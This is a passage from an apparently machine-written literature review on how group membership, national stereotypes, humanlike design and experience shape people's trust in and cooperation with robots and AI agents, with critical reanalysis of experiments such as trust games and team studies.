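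The students rated the same robot's design differently depending on its name, so the label clearly affected their judgment. But the effect could have come from what Germans think of Turkey or Turkish engineering, rather than from seeing Armin as one of their own. Jarrett points out that the researchers didn't measure the students' prejudice against Turks. *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception* treats the country of manufacture as information that brings national stereotypes to mind, much as a chatbot's party affiliation brings political stereotypes to mind.

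Showing the same pictures to students in Turkey would separate the two explanations. Turkish students should prefer Arman if people favour their own group, but Armin, as the German students did, if Germany's reputation for engineering explains the result. The Singaporeans ranked a British accent above their own, which suggests that the second outcome is possible. *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI* also cites other work in which an agent made a bad impression by matching its users' group.

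Häring, Kuchenbrandt and André (2014), in *Would you like to play with me?*, used a game instead of pictures. They seated each of 38 German participants at a touch-screen table with two NAO robots, one as the participant's partner and the other as the opponent. The robot MAIK wore a German flag, and the experimenters said that German students had programmed it. MALIK wore an Egyptian flag and supposedly came from a group of Egyptian guest students. In each round, one player drew an adjective, the other two each offered a noun, and the first player gave a point to the better match. Participants could enter a lottery for 50 euros if they and their partner together scored more than double the opponent's points.

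Participants rated MAIK slightly higher than MALIK on seven-point scales, with 4.84 against 4.58 for competence (*p* = 0.08) and 2.22 against 2.06 for having a mind (*p* = 0.05). They felt closer to MAIK than to MALIK when MAIK was their partner (3.69 against 2.87), but about equally close to both when MALIK was their partner. As with the blue computer, a shared label had more effect when it came with a shared goal.

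The game also measured behaviour, because each participant handed out seven points. On average, participants gave MAIK about 4.4 points when it was their partner and MALIK just under 4 when it was. Four is the smallest number that favours a partner. Häring and colleagues compared each average with four, found that only MAIK's was significantly higher, and concluded that people cooperate more with an ingroup robot. But they didn't compare the two averages with each other. That comparison, calculated from the published figures, gives a *p* of about 0.11, so the experiment is weak evidence of a difference in cooperation. Giving a robot a point for a good noun also does it a favour without showing that the participant would depend on its judgement.

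### Arbitrary groups, and the first direct test of trust

Häring and colleagues admit that stereotypes about Germans and Egyptians could have affected their results, but argue that arbitrary groups produce a similar bias. They rely on an experiment, which Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues also reported in *Minimal group* (2011), in which researchers put 45 people either in the same group as a NAO robot or in a different one. The groups differed by colour, according to Steain and colleagues. People rated the robot more positively and attributed more human qualities to it when it was in their group.

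National stereotypes can't explain that result, and neither can the robot's design, which was the same for everyone. Anthropomorphism therefore depends partly on whether the robot belongs to the person's own group. It is less clear why participants in the robot's group were also more willing to interact with robots in general, since social identity theory predicts a preference only for the robot in one's own colour. Perhaps they enjoyed being grouped with a robot and so felt warmer toward other robots, or perhaps being grouped with a machine made them think of themselves as people who get on with machines.

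In *The impact of intergroup bias on trust and approach behaviour* (2017), Deligianis, Stanton and colleagues directly tested whether placing people in a robot's group affects their trust in it. In their first experiment, they assigned people to a "robot" group or a "computer" group. Each person then played a cooperative game with a NAO robot, in which both tracked moving objects on a screen and the robot suggested answers. The researchers expected people in the robot group to sit closer to the NAO and to accept its answers more often.

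Group membership affected how close people sat to the robot but not how often they took its answers. Task difficulty did affect how often they took them, perhaps because people turn to a partner when they can't see the answer themselves. The second experiment put everyone in the robot group and gave the NAO three levels of humanlike movement. Similarly, movement influenced how people approached the robot but had no significant effect on whether they took its answers.

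Seating distance is a behaviour, but it reflects liking, since people generally keep closer to those they like. Psychologists therefore use distance to detect attitudes that people won't admit to. So the two measures fit what we would expect from research on human attraction: a visible effect on warmth towards the partner and little or none on reliance.

The group label may have made participants more confident about working with the NAO without making them feel that they and the robot belonged together. Steain and colleagues, two of whom worked on both studies, describe the label as changing how suited participants thought they were to working in a team with a robot. Participants who had just learned that they were well suited may have sat closer because of that confidence.

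### The black sheep

In the black sheep effect, people judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider. For example, they are angrier at a teammate who defects to a rival team than at a rival who defects. Social identity theory explains this with the same motive as ingroup bias, since disowning an embarrassing member protects the group's image. If the effect occurs with robots, users could think worse of an unreliable agent when it is on their team.

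Steain and colleagues looked for the effect with psychology students at Western Sydney University. The students played the shell game, tracking an object hidden under one of three cups as the cups were quickly shuffled. Two identical NAO robots helped them. Psyc Bot supposedly ran on an algorithm by psychologists at the students' own university, and Eng Bot on one by engineers in Cape Town. After a student chose a cup, a robot could disagree and propose another before the student gave a final answer. The researchers measured reliance by how often students switched to a robot's answer when it disagreed. An experimenter in the next room controlled both robots.

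The first experiment, with 18 students, tested for ordinary ingroup bias. Students placed their chairs closer to Psyc Bot than to Eng Bot (136 cm against 150 cm). The published *p*-value of 0.028 matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.055. The clearest result was that 15 of the 18 chose Psyc Bot when asked to pick one robot for a further task. But students followed Psyc Bot's advice no more often than Eng Bot's.

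The game gave ingroup bias little opportunity to affect advice-taking. In 16 of the 24 hard rounds, the two robots disagreed with the student and with each other. A preference for one's own robot should have shown most clearly in those rounds, but no student followed either robot in any of them. When both robots proposed the same cup, students switched 54% of the time. They evidently treated the robots' choices as two votes, which left no majority when the robots and the student each chose a different cup.

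The second experiment, with 72 students, avoided this by having the robots take turns. The researchers also varied the robots' warmth, through posture and gaze, and their competence, by making one correct in 90% of rounds and the other in 70%. Warmth made no significant difference. Students never learned who had been right and noticed only how often each robot contradicted them, which the less competent robot did more often.

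Steain and colleagues report that students rated a disagreeable Psyc Bot, the robot from their own university, below a disagreeable Eng Bot on intelligence, humanlikeness, warmth, eyesight and trustworthiness. Judging a dissenter from one's own group more harshly is called the black sheep effect. Students took Eng Bot's advice less often when it was the disagreeable one, while they still took Psyc Bot's about equally often either way.

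The ratings are hard to interpret because the two robots always had opposite levels of competence. A student with a disagreeable Psyc Bot also had an agreeable Eng Bot for comparison, and anyone would look bad beside a partner who keeps agreeing. The distances make the problem visible. Assuming that the conditions were equal in size, the published averages imply these distances between the student's chair and each robot:

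| | Psyc Bot (own group) | Eng Bot (other group) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable robot | 147 cm | 134 cm |
| Disagreeable robot | 151 cm | 144 cm |

Students sat further from Psyc Bot than from Eng Bot whether it agreed or disagreed, the reverse of the first experiment. If Psyc Bot had been a black sheep, they should have sat further from it when it disagreed but closer when it agreed. The ingroup bias that the black sheep effect presupposes had disappeared. Perhaps the cover story was too weak to produce that bias reliably, and Steain and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether students felt attached to their university or to psychology. The story also gave students a reason to expect Psyc Bot to be good at the game, since its programmers supposedly understood human vision, so some of their disappointment could have been unrelated to loyalty.

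### Sharing wins and losses with a robot

Teams usually have something at stake, but the label experiments mostly left this out. In *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues (2021) built an online game with stakes. They recruited 361 people for four experiments and analysed the answers of 298. Two of the experiments, with 180 people in total, involved robots.

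In each round, players had to react as fast as possible when a black square turned white. The team with the faster average gained five points, and the other team lost two. In the robot experiments, each participant played with a human and two robots, and teamed up with each of them for ten rounds. One experiment used Cozmo, a small toy-like robot, and the other used NAO. All the other players were really computer programs. After each round, participants rated how good and how bad the outcome for each player made them feel.

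The researchers counted feeling good about a player's win, or bad about a loss, as empathy, and feeling good about a loss as schadenfreude (pleasure at someone else's misfortune). People felt more empathy for teammates and more schadenfreude towards opponents, and whether the player was a person or a robot made hardly any difference. With Cozmo, people's pleasure in an opponent's loss exceeded their pleasure in a teammate's by 0.35 for human players and 0.34 for robots, on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, Fraune reports that people favour human teammates over robot ones.

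The equal treatment of humans and robots is weaker support for social identity theory than it appears, because the rules of the game can explain much of it. One team's loss was always the other's win, and the fastest tenth of teams earned a bonus of 20 pounds. When participants felt good about an opponent's loss, they had just won, so they may have been pleased about winning whether the opponent was a person or a robot. An experimenter could test this by adding rounds in which opponents lose points to a third team and the participant's own score stays the same.

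Participants rated how much they valued, liked and felt connected to each team. Those who identified more strongly with their own team, rating it further above the other, showed a larger bias with both humans and robots. Social identity theory predicts this, but we would also see it if some people care more about winning, since they would feel more attached to their team and also enjoy the opponents' defeats more.

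Humanlikeness had no consistent effect. De Jong and colleagues had expected the bias to be smallest for Cozmo, larger for NAO and largest for humans. Ratings of feeling good differed between the robots (*p* = 0.025), but ratings of feeling bad didn't. The difference seemed to come from people minding less when a Cozmo on their own team lost. An unplanned analysis found a weaker bias towards Cozmo and a stronger one towards NAO among participants who believed that they were really playing with robots, which is worth testing again.

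The teams were also less arbitrary than they seem, because the researchers told participants that the game had sorted players by their pattern of responses, which suggests that teammates are alike. Similarity can hardly explain the results here, since everyone then played alongside every other player, but it could explain results in an experiment with fixed teams.

### When trust comes before the team

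The studies so far treated the group as a possible cause of trust. *Trusting Robots in Teams* (You and Robert) tried to strengthen both the group and the trust. In 54 two-person teams, each person operated a small Lego robot by remote control, and the teams raced to carry five water bottles across an obstacle course. Some teams chose a team name, wore basketball shirts with their university's name, and dressed their robots in baby clothes with the same name. Separately from this group treatment, some participants first built their own robot from a kit.

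The shirts and the name raised stated trust in the human teammate from 3.61 to 3.98 on a five-point scale. Trust in the robots rose only from 2.49 to 2.68, which was not significant. Building the robots raised trust in them (2.76 against 2.42), and trust was highest in teams that had both built and dressed them. A team identity may therefore raise trust in a robot only when people already have some other tie to it, much as the blue label needed a shared evaluation. With so few teams, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect half the size of the one on human teammates. The robots also went wherever their operators steered them, so they had little opportunity to betray anyone's trust.

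You and Robert also conclude that trust in robots improves performance, because teams that trusted their robots more finished faster. But the participants answered the trust questions after the race, when they already knew their time, so finishing fast may have made them trust their robots more. The comparison between teams with and without shirts doesn't have this problem, because teams were assigned to those conditions at random.

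Trust can also lead people to see a robot as part of their group. In *I Trust You So You are Part of Our Team*, Oberhofer (2025) observed 18 teams, each with three people and one social robot. The study found that trust in the group can encourage trust in the robot. People who trusted the robot saw its actions as better for the group, which made them see it more as a member of the ingroup.

It is hard to tell which attitude came first when they develop together in a single session, because a person who already thinks of the robot as a teammate will probably also see its actions in a better light. Eighteen teams is also a small sample, since members of the same team influence each other and so aren't fully independent cases. But the idea is plausible. If people normally decide who is on their side by watching how they behave, a name or a shirt would have little effect until the robot had acted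 like a teammate, which would explain why labels alone have done so little for reliance.

This reverse path can't account for results in which experimenters assigned the group, as Deligianis and colleagues did, but it affects every result that depends on how strongly people feel that an agent belongs. For example, a company might find that customers who call its assistant "part of the team" follow more of its advice, and so give the assistant a staff badge. But the customers may have started calling it that after the advice turned out well.

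An experiment could test whether trust produces belonging or belonging produces trust by varying each separately. Some participants would see a robot give either mostly right or mostly wrong answers, then say whether it felt like one of them. Others would learn from a visible coin toss whether the robot was on their team, then decide how much of its advice to take. If trust mainly produces belonging, the robot's record should strongly affect how far it seems to belong, and the coin toss should barely affect how much advice people take. If belonging mainly produces trust, the coin toss should affect how much advice people take even when they know nothing else about the robot.

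## Shared group and humanlikeness combined

A team label may do little to raise trust in a machine that users can't picture as a teammate. If so, experiments that label only one kind of machine could miss an effect that the same label would have for an agent with a face and a voice. A common and stronger claim is that people trust humanlike agents from their own group most. Testing this claim requires varying both group membership and humanlikeness in the same study.

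### What a two-by-two design can show

In a two-by-two design, the agent belongs either to the participant's group or to another one, and is either humanlike or machinelike. The table shows invented average transfers in a 10-token trust game for three ways in which these cues might combine.

| Invented pattern | Machinelike, outgroup | Humanlike, outgroup | Machinelike, ingroup | Humanlike, ingroup |
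|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cues add up | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Each cue works only with the other | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Either cue is enough | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In every row, no agent receives more tokens than the humanlike ingroup agent, so all three patterns are loosely compatible with the claim. The averages don't distinguish the patterns either, because in every row ingroup agents receive one token more on average than outgroup agents, and humanlike agents receive one more than machinelike ones. Statisticians call these average differences main effects. A study could therefore find a main effect of humanlikeness even if a human face made no difference to how many tokens an outgroup agent received.

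The patterns differ in their interaction, which is how much more humanlikeness adds inside the group than outside it:

interaction = (humanlike ingroup − machinelike ingroup) − (humanlike outgroup − machinelike outgroup)

The interaction between shared group and humanlikeness is 0 when their effects add up, 2 when each works only with the other, and −2 when either is enough. For a company, a positive interaction means a lifelike face has less effect on customers who see its assistant as an outsider. A negative interaction means the face adds little for customers who already see the assistant as one of their own.

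Theory gives reasons to expect either a positive or a negative interaction between shared group and humanlikeness. Fraune draws on the idea that people gain more from belonging to a group when they seem typical of it. A humanlike robot is a more typical member of a human team than a machinelike one, so it should benefit more from joining, which would make the interaction positive. de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, start from the view that people treat machines as an outgroup by default, but that sharing another category with a machine can make up for this. Someone who sees an agent as a compatriot should then care less that it is a machine, which would make the interaction negative.

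The limit on transfers in a trust game can also produce a negative interaction. In Kleinert and colleagues' game, 47% of participants sent the maximum. If many people already send everything to a humanlike opponent, they can't send more to a humanlike teammate.

### Trust games in China and the United States

Sun and colleagues tested the claim most directly, in their Chinese and American trust games. People trusted ingroup agents more than outgroup agents and humanoid agents more than non-humanoid ones, and the two cues interacted. Human data would lead us to expect the group effect. Vermue, Meleady and Seger (2019), in *Member-to-member generalisation in trust behaviour*, describe ingroup favouritism in trust games as very robust, and cite work that found it even in minimal groups.

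The most important detail missing from the abstract by Sun and colleagues is the direction of the interaction. Main effects plus an interaction could mean that each cue works only alongside the other, or that either is enough alone. The abstract also leaves out the amounts sent, the effect sizes, what the AI did with the money, and how the researchers created the groups or made an agent humanoid. If they used nationality, for example, the preference could partly reflect a country's reputation, as it could when German students preferred a robot called Armin to one called Arman.

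Each study had 160 people, a modest sample for detecting an interaction. Sun and colleagues used a mixed design, which normally means that each participant sees both versions of one cue but only one version of the other. That would leave 80 people in each between-participants group. If each person's two transfers correlate at 0.5, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction is at least 0.44 standard deviations, or about 1.3 tokens when the standard deviation is 3. Still, two studies in different countries are much better evidence than one.

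The effect of humanlikeness also conflicts with the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, in which about 600 people per group sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike chatbots. A positive interaction between shared group and humanlikeness could explain the conflict. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, which made it effectively an opponent, and humanlike design might not increase trust in an opponent. Alternatively, Sun and colleagues' participants may have seen both a humanoid and a non-humanoid agent and guessed the study's purpose, whereas each participant in the larger study met only one chatbot.

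In their American study, Sun and colleagues also identified emotional connection as a mediator, a step through which a cue has its effect. A mediation analysis estimates how much the cue raises emotional connection and how strongly connection predicts the amount sent among people who saw the same cue, then multiplies the two estimates. Experimenters can randomly assign the cue but not the connection, so people may feel close to an agent because they trust it, just as trusting a robot can lead them to see it as a teammate.

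### Sparing a robot teammate

Fraune's experiment with armbands also crossed group with humanlikeness. The two teams competed at guessing prices, and the team whose average guess was closer to the real price won the round. One member of the winning team then chose a blast of noise for each of the eight players, including themselves. The levels ran from 80 to 135 decibels, and each could go to only one player, so students couldn't treat everyone equally. The experimenter told students that the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for the humans. In reality, the computer simulated the other players' choices and never played a student anything above 100 decibels.

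Team membership had the largest effect on noise, accounting for 59% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 18% for whether the player was a human or a robot. Students gave softer blasts to robots on their own team than to humans on the other team, and this preference did not depend significantly on whether the robots were talking NAOs or beeping Creates.

Students blasted a Create on their own team less than they blasted the human opponents, yet felt less positive about it (3.05 against 3.84 out of 7). With NAOs, they felt slightly more positive about the robot teammates than about the human opponents (3.81 against 3.67). Students were evidently willing to protect a machine because it was on their team, even if they were not especially fond of it.

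The difference between the noise that students gave to humans and to robots was smaller when the robots were humanlike NAOs (*p* = 0.039), and so was the difference in how much students liked them. The averages for the robots alone form a two-by-two table, with both ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Robot | How much students liked it | How far students felt part of a group with it |
|---|---|---|
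| Create on the other team | 5.00 | 3.53 |
| NAO on the other team | 5.54 | 3.63 |
| Create on the student's team | 5.34 | 4.12 |
| NAO on the student's team | 5.86 | 4.77 |

The effects of shared group and humanlike design on liking are almost exactly additive. A NAO scores about half a point more than a Create on either team, and a teammate scores about a third of a point more than an opponent. For the sense of being a group, the pattern looks more like a positive interaction, because humanlike design adds 0.65 points for teammates and only 0.10 for opponents. But the interaction was not significant in Fraune's tests for liking (*p* = 0.59), the sense of being a group (*p* = 0.19) or noise (*p* = 0.10).

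The experiment was too small to rule out an interaction. Only 45 students met NAOs and 36 met Creates, so a comparison between them has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.63 standard deviations. Fraune acknowledges that a larger sample might have supported the predicted interactions.

Some of Fraune's other results are harder to use. The paper's text reports that students attributed more agency and feeling to robots on their own team than to human opponents, but the averages, which are more believable, show the opposite. For the capacity to feel, for example, robot teammates scored 3.67 and human opponents 5.46.

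None of this is evidence about trust, because a student who gives a robot a soft blast doesn't depend on the robot's honesty or skill and loses nothing if it turns out to be useless. The choice is a moral one about whom to hurt. It also involved a small sacrifice, since a student who gave the quietest level to a robot couldn't also take it, which makes the choice more like generosity. Students may also have been protecting useful players, because those who found a robot teammate more useful gave it softer blasts (a correlation of −0.33).

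### A compatriot's face on a machine

de Melo and Terada measured cooperation in an experiment with 468 Americans and 477 Japanese. Participants played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, presented as a choice between two investment projects. If both players chose the green project, each got 5 points, and if both chose the blue one, each got 4. If they chose differently, the green investor got 2 and the blue investor got 7. Choosing green therefore meant cooperating, at the risk of exploitation. Each point bought a ticket in a lottery for about 30 dollars.

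The researchers told participants that the other player was either a person or an autonomous machine. All participants played against the same program, which chose blue in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. It had a virtual face typical of either the United States or Japan. Because the "machine" always looked human, the experiment varied shared culture and whether participants believed their partner was a machine, but not humanlike design.

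The table shows how often participants cooperated. De Melo and Terada report the two figures for partners from the other culture. The figures for partners from the participant's own culture are estimates, based on the average for those partners (37.3%) and the finding that people and machines hardly differed.

| Partner's face | Described as a person | Described as a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Other culture | 41% | 34% |
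| Own culture | about 37% | about 37% |

Participants cooperated significantly less with a machine than with a person when the partner's face was from a foreign culture (*p* = 0.042), but not when it was from their own. De Melo and Terada conclude that a shared culture can reduce people's bias against machines. This is the negative interaction their theory predicts, in which being human matters less when the partner shares the participant's culture.

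The evidence that sharing a culture narrows the gap between cooperation with humans and with machines is weaker than it looks. de Melo and Terada analysed the two cultures separately, and finding a significant gap in one but not the other doesn't show that the gaps differ. A direct comparison, estimated from the published figures, gives a *p* of about 0.15. Participants cooperated about 3 points more with a machine from their own culture than with a foreign one, but about 4 points less with a person from their own culture than with a foreigner, so sharing a culture didn't raise cooperation overall. de Melo and Terada suggest that some participants made an extra effort to be fair to foreign people, so as not to seem prejudiced, but not to foreign machines. If so, part of the apparent bias against machines is extra politeness towards humans.

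The program's facial expressions had a much larger effect. Cooperative faces showed joy after both players had cooperated and regret after exploiting the participant, while competitive faces showed the reverse. Participants cooperated in about 45% of rounds with the cooperative faces and 29% with the competitive ones, whichever culture the face came from. With the cooperative faces, they also treated foreign machines and foreign people about equally. Since both kinds of face smiled, participants were responding to what a smile implied about the partner's intentions, not just to how humanlike it made the machine.

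Samson and Zaleskiewicz found a similar pattern in their trust game with "partners" and "opponents". People sent an opponent 4.85 tokens if it was human and 3.47 if it was an AI, but they sent a partner about 6.3 tokens either way. This interaction between being a partner and being human was just significant (*p* = 0.04). The result is closer to a pattern where one reason for trust is enough than to one where the cues only work together. But the partner supposedly wanted the best for the participant, and a shared nationality or a coloured armband does not give people that reason to send tokens.

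### Hiring an AI from one's own party

*An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026) describes a planned experiment, registered in January 2026, to measure the monetary value of group membership. Participants act as employers and divide tasks between two workers. The first is always a human from the participant's group. The second is another ingroup human, an outgroup human, an ingroup AI or an outgroup AI, depending on the session. Each session has 22 rounds in which the workers earn the employer different amounts per task.

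If the ingroup human earns 8 tokens a task and the AI earns 10, an employer with 100 tasks makes 1,000 tokens by giving them all to the AI and 900 by splitting them equally. An employer who splits them gives up 100 tokens to favour the human or to be fair to both. The session with two ingroup humans helps to separate these motives, because an employer who splits the work there too probably just likes fairness. Comparing the sessions then shows whether people give up as much to favour an ingroup AI over an outgroup one as they do with humans.

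Chen and colleagues plan to run the experiment twice, with 300 people each time. In one version the groups are Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers will choose the AI models that lean furthest towards each party. In the other, one group prefers paintings by Klee and the other prefers Kandinsky, and the researchers will ask the models which painter they prefer. Each group's AI could therefore be a different commercial model, so employers who favour one group's AI may be favouring its brand. The trial is due to run until the end of 2026, and they have not published results.

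The experiment measures favouritism, as Fraune's did, but with real money at stake. It can't show whether people trust humanlike ingroup agents most, because it compares humans with AI and doesn't vary how humanlike the AI is. Employers also know what each worker will earn them, so they don't need to trust anyone.

### Kindness, trust and advice

Only Sun and colleagues crossed shared group with humanlike design and measured what they called trust. How far their result can be relied on depends partly on whether sending money to a program in a game measures trust. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers dispute what the game measures, but also that its results correlate with other measures of trust and do not simply reflect altruism.

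Generosity is a bigger problem for a two-by-two experiment than for one that compares similar agents, because a shared group and a humanlike design could each make people more generous. The students in Fraune's study were kind to their robot teammates with nothing to gain from it. To use invented figures, people might send 6 tokens to a humanlike teammate and 4 to a machinelike opponent in a trust game, but give them 3 and 1 in a dictator game, where neither can return anything. Subtracting the gifts leaves 3 tokens for each agent, so the apparent difference in trust is entirely due to generosity. Sun and colleagues' abstract doesn't mention a control for this.

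First impressions also have the most influence in one-shot games, and research with human partners suggests that this influence can fade quickly. In *Trusting the Voice* (Zhong and Shang, 2026), a sham test gave 60 women in China a "red" or "blue" personality type. The women then invested in men identified only by a voice and one of these types. Before they had any feedback, they invested more in men with attractive voices and in men of their own colour. The two effects were independent, which fits the pattern where cues add up. Both effects disappeared once the women had seen whether the men returned any money.

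Something similar may happen with machines in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a repeated group game in which labelling one member as AI changed people's contributions by less than 5% of their endowment. The rest of the group's behaviour affected contributions far more. But players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't reward or punish the AI individually. Players in Godazgar and colleagues' study could, and their penalty for the AI label did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

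The claim has the least support for advice-taking. The first experiment in *The impact of intergroup bias on trust and approach behaviour* used a humanoid robot, and sharing a group with it did not significantly change how often people accepted its answers. The second put everyone in the robot's group, and humanlike movement made no significant difference either. If each cue worked only with the other, both experiments should have found an effect. The null results count against a large positive interaction for advice-taking, but not against a small one.

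The conflict with the trust games may be only apparent, because the two tasks require different things of the agent. People sending money have to judge whether the receiver will be fair, which a shared group or a friendly face could reasonably affect. An armband has no bearing on whether a robot can see moving objects better than they can, which is what people have to judge before accepting its answer. In Samson and Zaleskiewicz's game, describing the other player as well-meaning raised transfers by 2.15 tokens, compared with 0.67 for describing it as highly skilled. Competence mattered more than warmth for Kadambi and colleagues' chatbots, which gave information.

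If this is right, a shared group and a human face should matter most when users doubt an agent's motives. For example, they might affect whether a traveller believes an assistant recommends a hotel for the traveller's benefit or to earn a commission. They should matter much less when the traveller only wants to know whether the assistant has the right train times.

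## First impressions against performance

A shared accent or team name gives people a reason to trust an agent before it has done anything. Once a travel assistant has booked ten hotels, its user can also judge it by how the hotels turned out. Most experiments on similarity lasted a single session, and many only a few minutes, so they measured something close to a first impression. How much that impression matters to someone who uses the assistant for a year depends on how quickly experience replaces it.

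### How experience should change trust

Suppose that two travellers use the same assistant, which is right 70% of the time. One shares its opinions and accent, and she expects it to be right 80% of the time. The other has nothing in common with it, and he expects 60%. Statisticians often describe an uncertain expectation of this kind with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters that work like counts of imagined successes and failures. The first traveller's expectation is Beta(8, 2), as if she had already seen the assistant succeed eight times and fail twice. The second traveller's is Beta(6, 4). Each then adds the assistant's real results to the imagined ones:

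expected reliability = (imagined successes + real successes) / (imagined tasks + real tasks)

| Assistant's real record | Similar traveller expects | Dissimilar traveller expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 7 right out of 10 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 28 right out of 40 | 36/50 = 0.72 | 34/50 = 0.68 | 0.04 |

After *n* tasks the gap is 2 / (10 + *n*), however well the assistant does, because both travellers add the same results to their totals. These figures are invented, and the gap closes more slowly when first impressions are firmer. Travellers with Beta(80, 20) and Beta(60, 40) also start at 0.80 and 0.60, but after 40 tasks they are still 0.14 apart. An impression from an accent is probably weak, while a political stereotype held for decades may be much firmer.

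Robot researchers have used the same distribution to predict trust. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) updates its estimate of a person's trust after each task the robot completes, and estimates a new user's initial trust from data on earlier users. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people worked with a robot that cleared objects from a table, and could step in before it picked one up. Their trust rose when they let the robot continue and it succeeded, and fell when it failed. Performance matters for advice too. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved their judgments further towards the advice of advisers they had reason to think were good.

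The model describes expected reliability, but liking may behave differently. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) argues that people can strongly prefer one of two agents that perform equally well. So the first traveller could keep liking her assistant more than the second does, long after they agree about how often it is right.

### When the gap stays open

In the model, both travellers see the same results and give them the same weight. Suppose instead that the first traveller ignores half of the assistant's mistakes, blaming them on bad luck or her own vague questions. After 28 successes and 12 failures, she counts only 6 failures and expects 36/44 ≈ 0.82, slightly more than she did at the start. The second traveller expects 0.68. Their expectations will still differ after more experience, because hers will settle at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15) ≈ 0.82 and his at 0.70.

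Similarity could also make people weigh errors more heavily, as in the black sheep effect. If the first traveller counted every failure twice, she would expect a success rate of 36/62 ≈ 0.58 after 40 tasks and trust the assistant less than the second traveller does.

The travellers may also see different amounts of evidence. If the second traveller is right 65% of the time on his own and expects the assistant to be right 60% of the time, he has no reason to consult it, so he may never find out that it would have helped him. On some questions, such as how to handle a quarrel with a sister, neither traveller may ever learn whether the advice was good.

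### What happens over repeated rounds

The longer experiments with artificial partners mostly varied whether the partner was labelled human or AI, so they test the model of similarity only by analogy. The few results on similarity itself are mixed. Zhong and Shang's participants stopped favouring men of their own colour once they had seen what the men returned, but Verberne and colleagues' participants still trusted the similar Bob more after a simulated drive.

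People adjust to a partner's record. The preprint *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* and a journal article by Hang, Ling and Liu describe a 50-round trust game with trustworthy or untrustworthy partners, presented as either humans or AIs. Over time, people invested more in the trustworthy partners and less in the untrustworthy ones. They reacted about equally strongly to unexpected gains and unexpected losses, as the model assumes. They also adapted when they had a new partner every round, so they were learning about partners in general as well as about individuals.

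This kind of learning goes wrong if people can't tell whose record is whose. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues gave a "selector" 10 points to keep or to invest in one of two candidates. The selector could first send each candidate a question. The chosen candidate then received 30 points and returned as many as it liked. Some candidates were people, who returned about 11 points on average, and others were GPT-4o bots, which returned about 19. The candidates changed every round, so selectors could learn only about types of candidate.

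In the first study, selectors didn't know bots were taking part, and they chose bots no more often than people. They expected a bot to return 13.7 points, more than 5 points below what bots actually returned. Their expectations of people started out accurate, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from people, who returned 9.7. They had apparently attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans.

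In the second study, an icon marked each candidate as a human or a bot. Selectors chose bots less often than humans at first, but within ten rounds they were choosing bots more often. They still underestimated the bots, though by less than before. The team's longer paper, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), describes the same pattern in three experiments with 975 people. The AI label put bots at a disadvantage at first, but it later made trust more accurate because people could learn separately how bots and humans behaved. A similarity cue would help in the same way only if similar agents behaved differently from dissimilar ones.

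In another experiment, labelling partners as human or AI seems to have changed how people interpreted losses. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners. Each partner was labelled human or AI, and a program decided whether it returned money, with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. People invested equally in human and AI partners at first, but over the rounds they invested more often in the AI partners and were less likely to stop after a loss. Tan and colleagues also fitted a learning model, in which each result moves a player's expectation part of the way towards it. Losses moved expectations less when the partner was labelled AI.

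This resembles the traveller who excuses half of the mistakes, and it had a similar effect. Investment in the two kinds of partner started level and then diverged, although both paid back at the same rates. How often an AI partner paid back did not significantly affect how investment in it changed over time. If a shared accent worked like this, its effect would grow with experience.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Who is AI?*, had 84 pairs of real people play 40 rounds, with each player labelled as either human or AI. Investors sent less when they were labelled as AI, and receivers returned more to investors labelled as human, but the labels did not affect how quickly players learned. This last result may differ from Tan and colleagues' because their partners paid back at random, whereas these partners could respond to what the investor had just sent.

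### Behaviour and labels in a group

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut) seems at first to show that behaviour matters more than labels. The researchers put 236 people in groups of three humans and one bot, which was labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally among the four players. Each token contributed earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to its giver, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

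People contributed 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had contributed in the previous round, and 0.28 more for each extra token they had contributed themselves. The bot's label made no detectable difference to contributions or to how people played a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards with another member of the group.

However, the bot's own behaviour had no detectable effect either. People contributed about as much whether the bot always gave everything, matched the group's average or always gave nothing. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust to how their group behaves, but it doesn't test whether an agent's record outweighs its label, because players saw only the group's total.

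### Trust after a mistake

For the Delft master's thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) had people build figures out of blocks with guidance from either a humanlike robot or a human who was secretly working for the experimenter. The teammate guided them correctly at first, then made a deliberate mistake, apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

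In Guo's study, people trusted the robot less than the human at the start, but their trust fell further after the human's mistake than after the robot's. Guo had expected the robot to lose more trust, because people often hold machines to a higher standard. After the apology, only trust in the robot returned to its original level.

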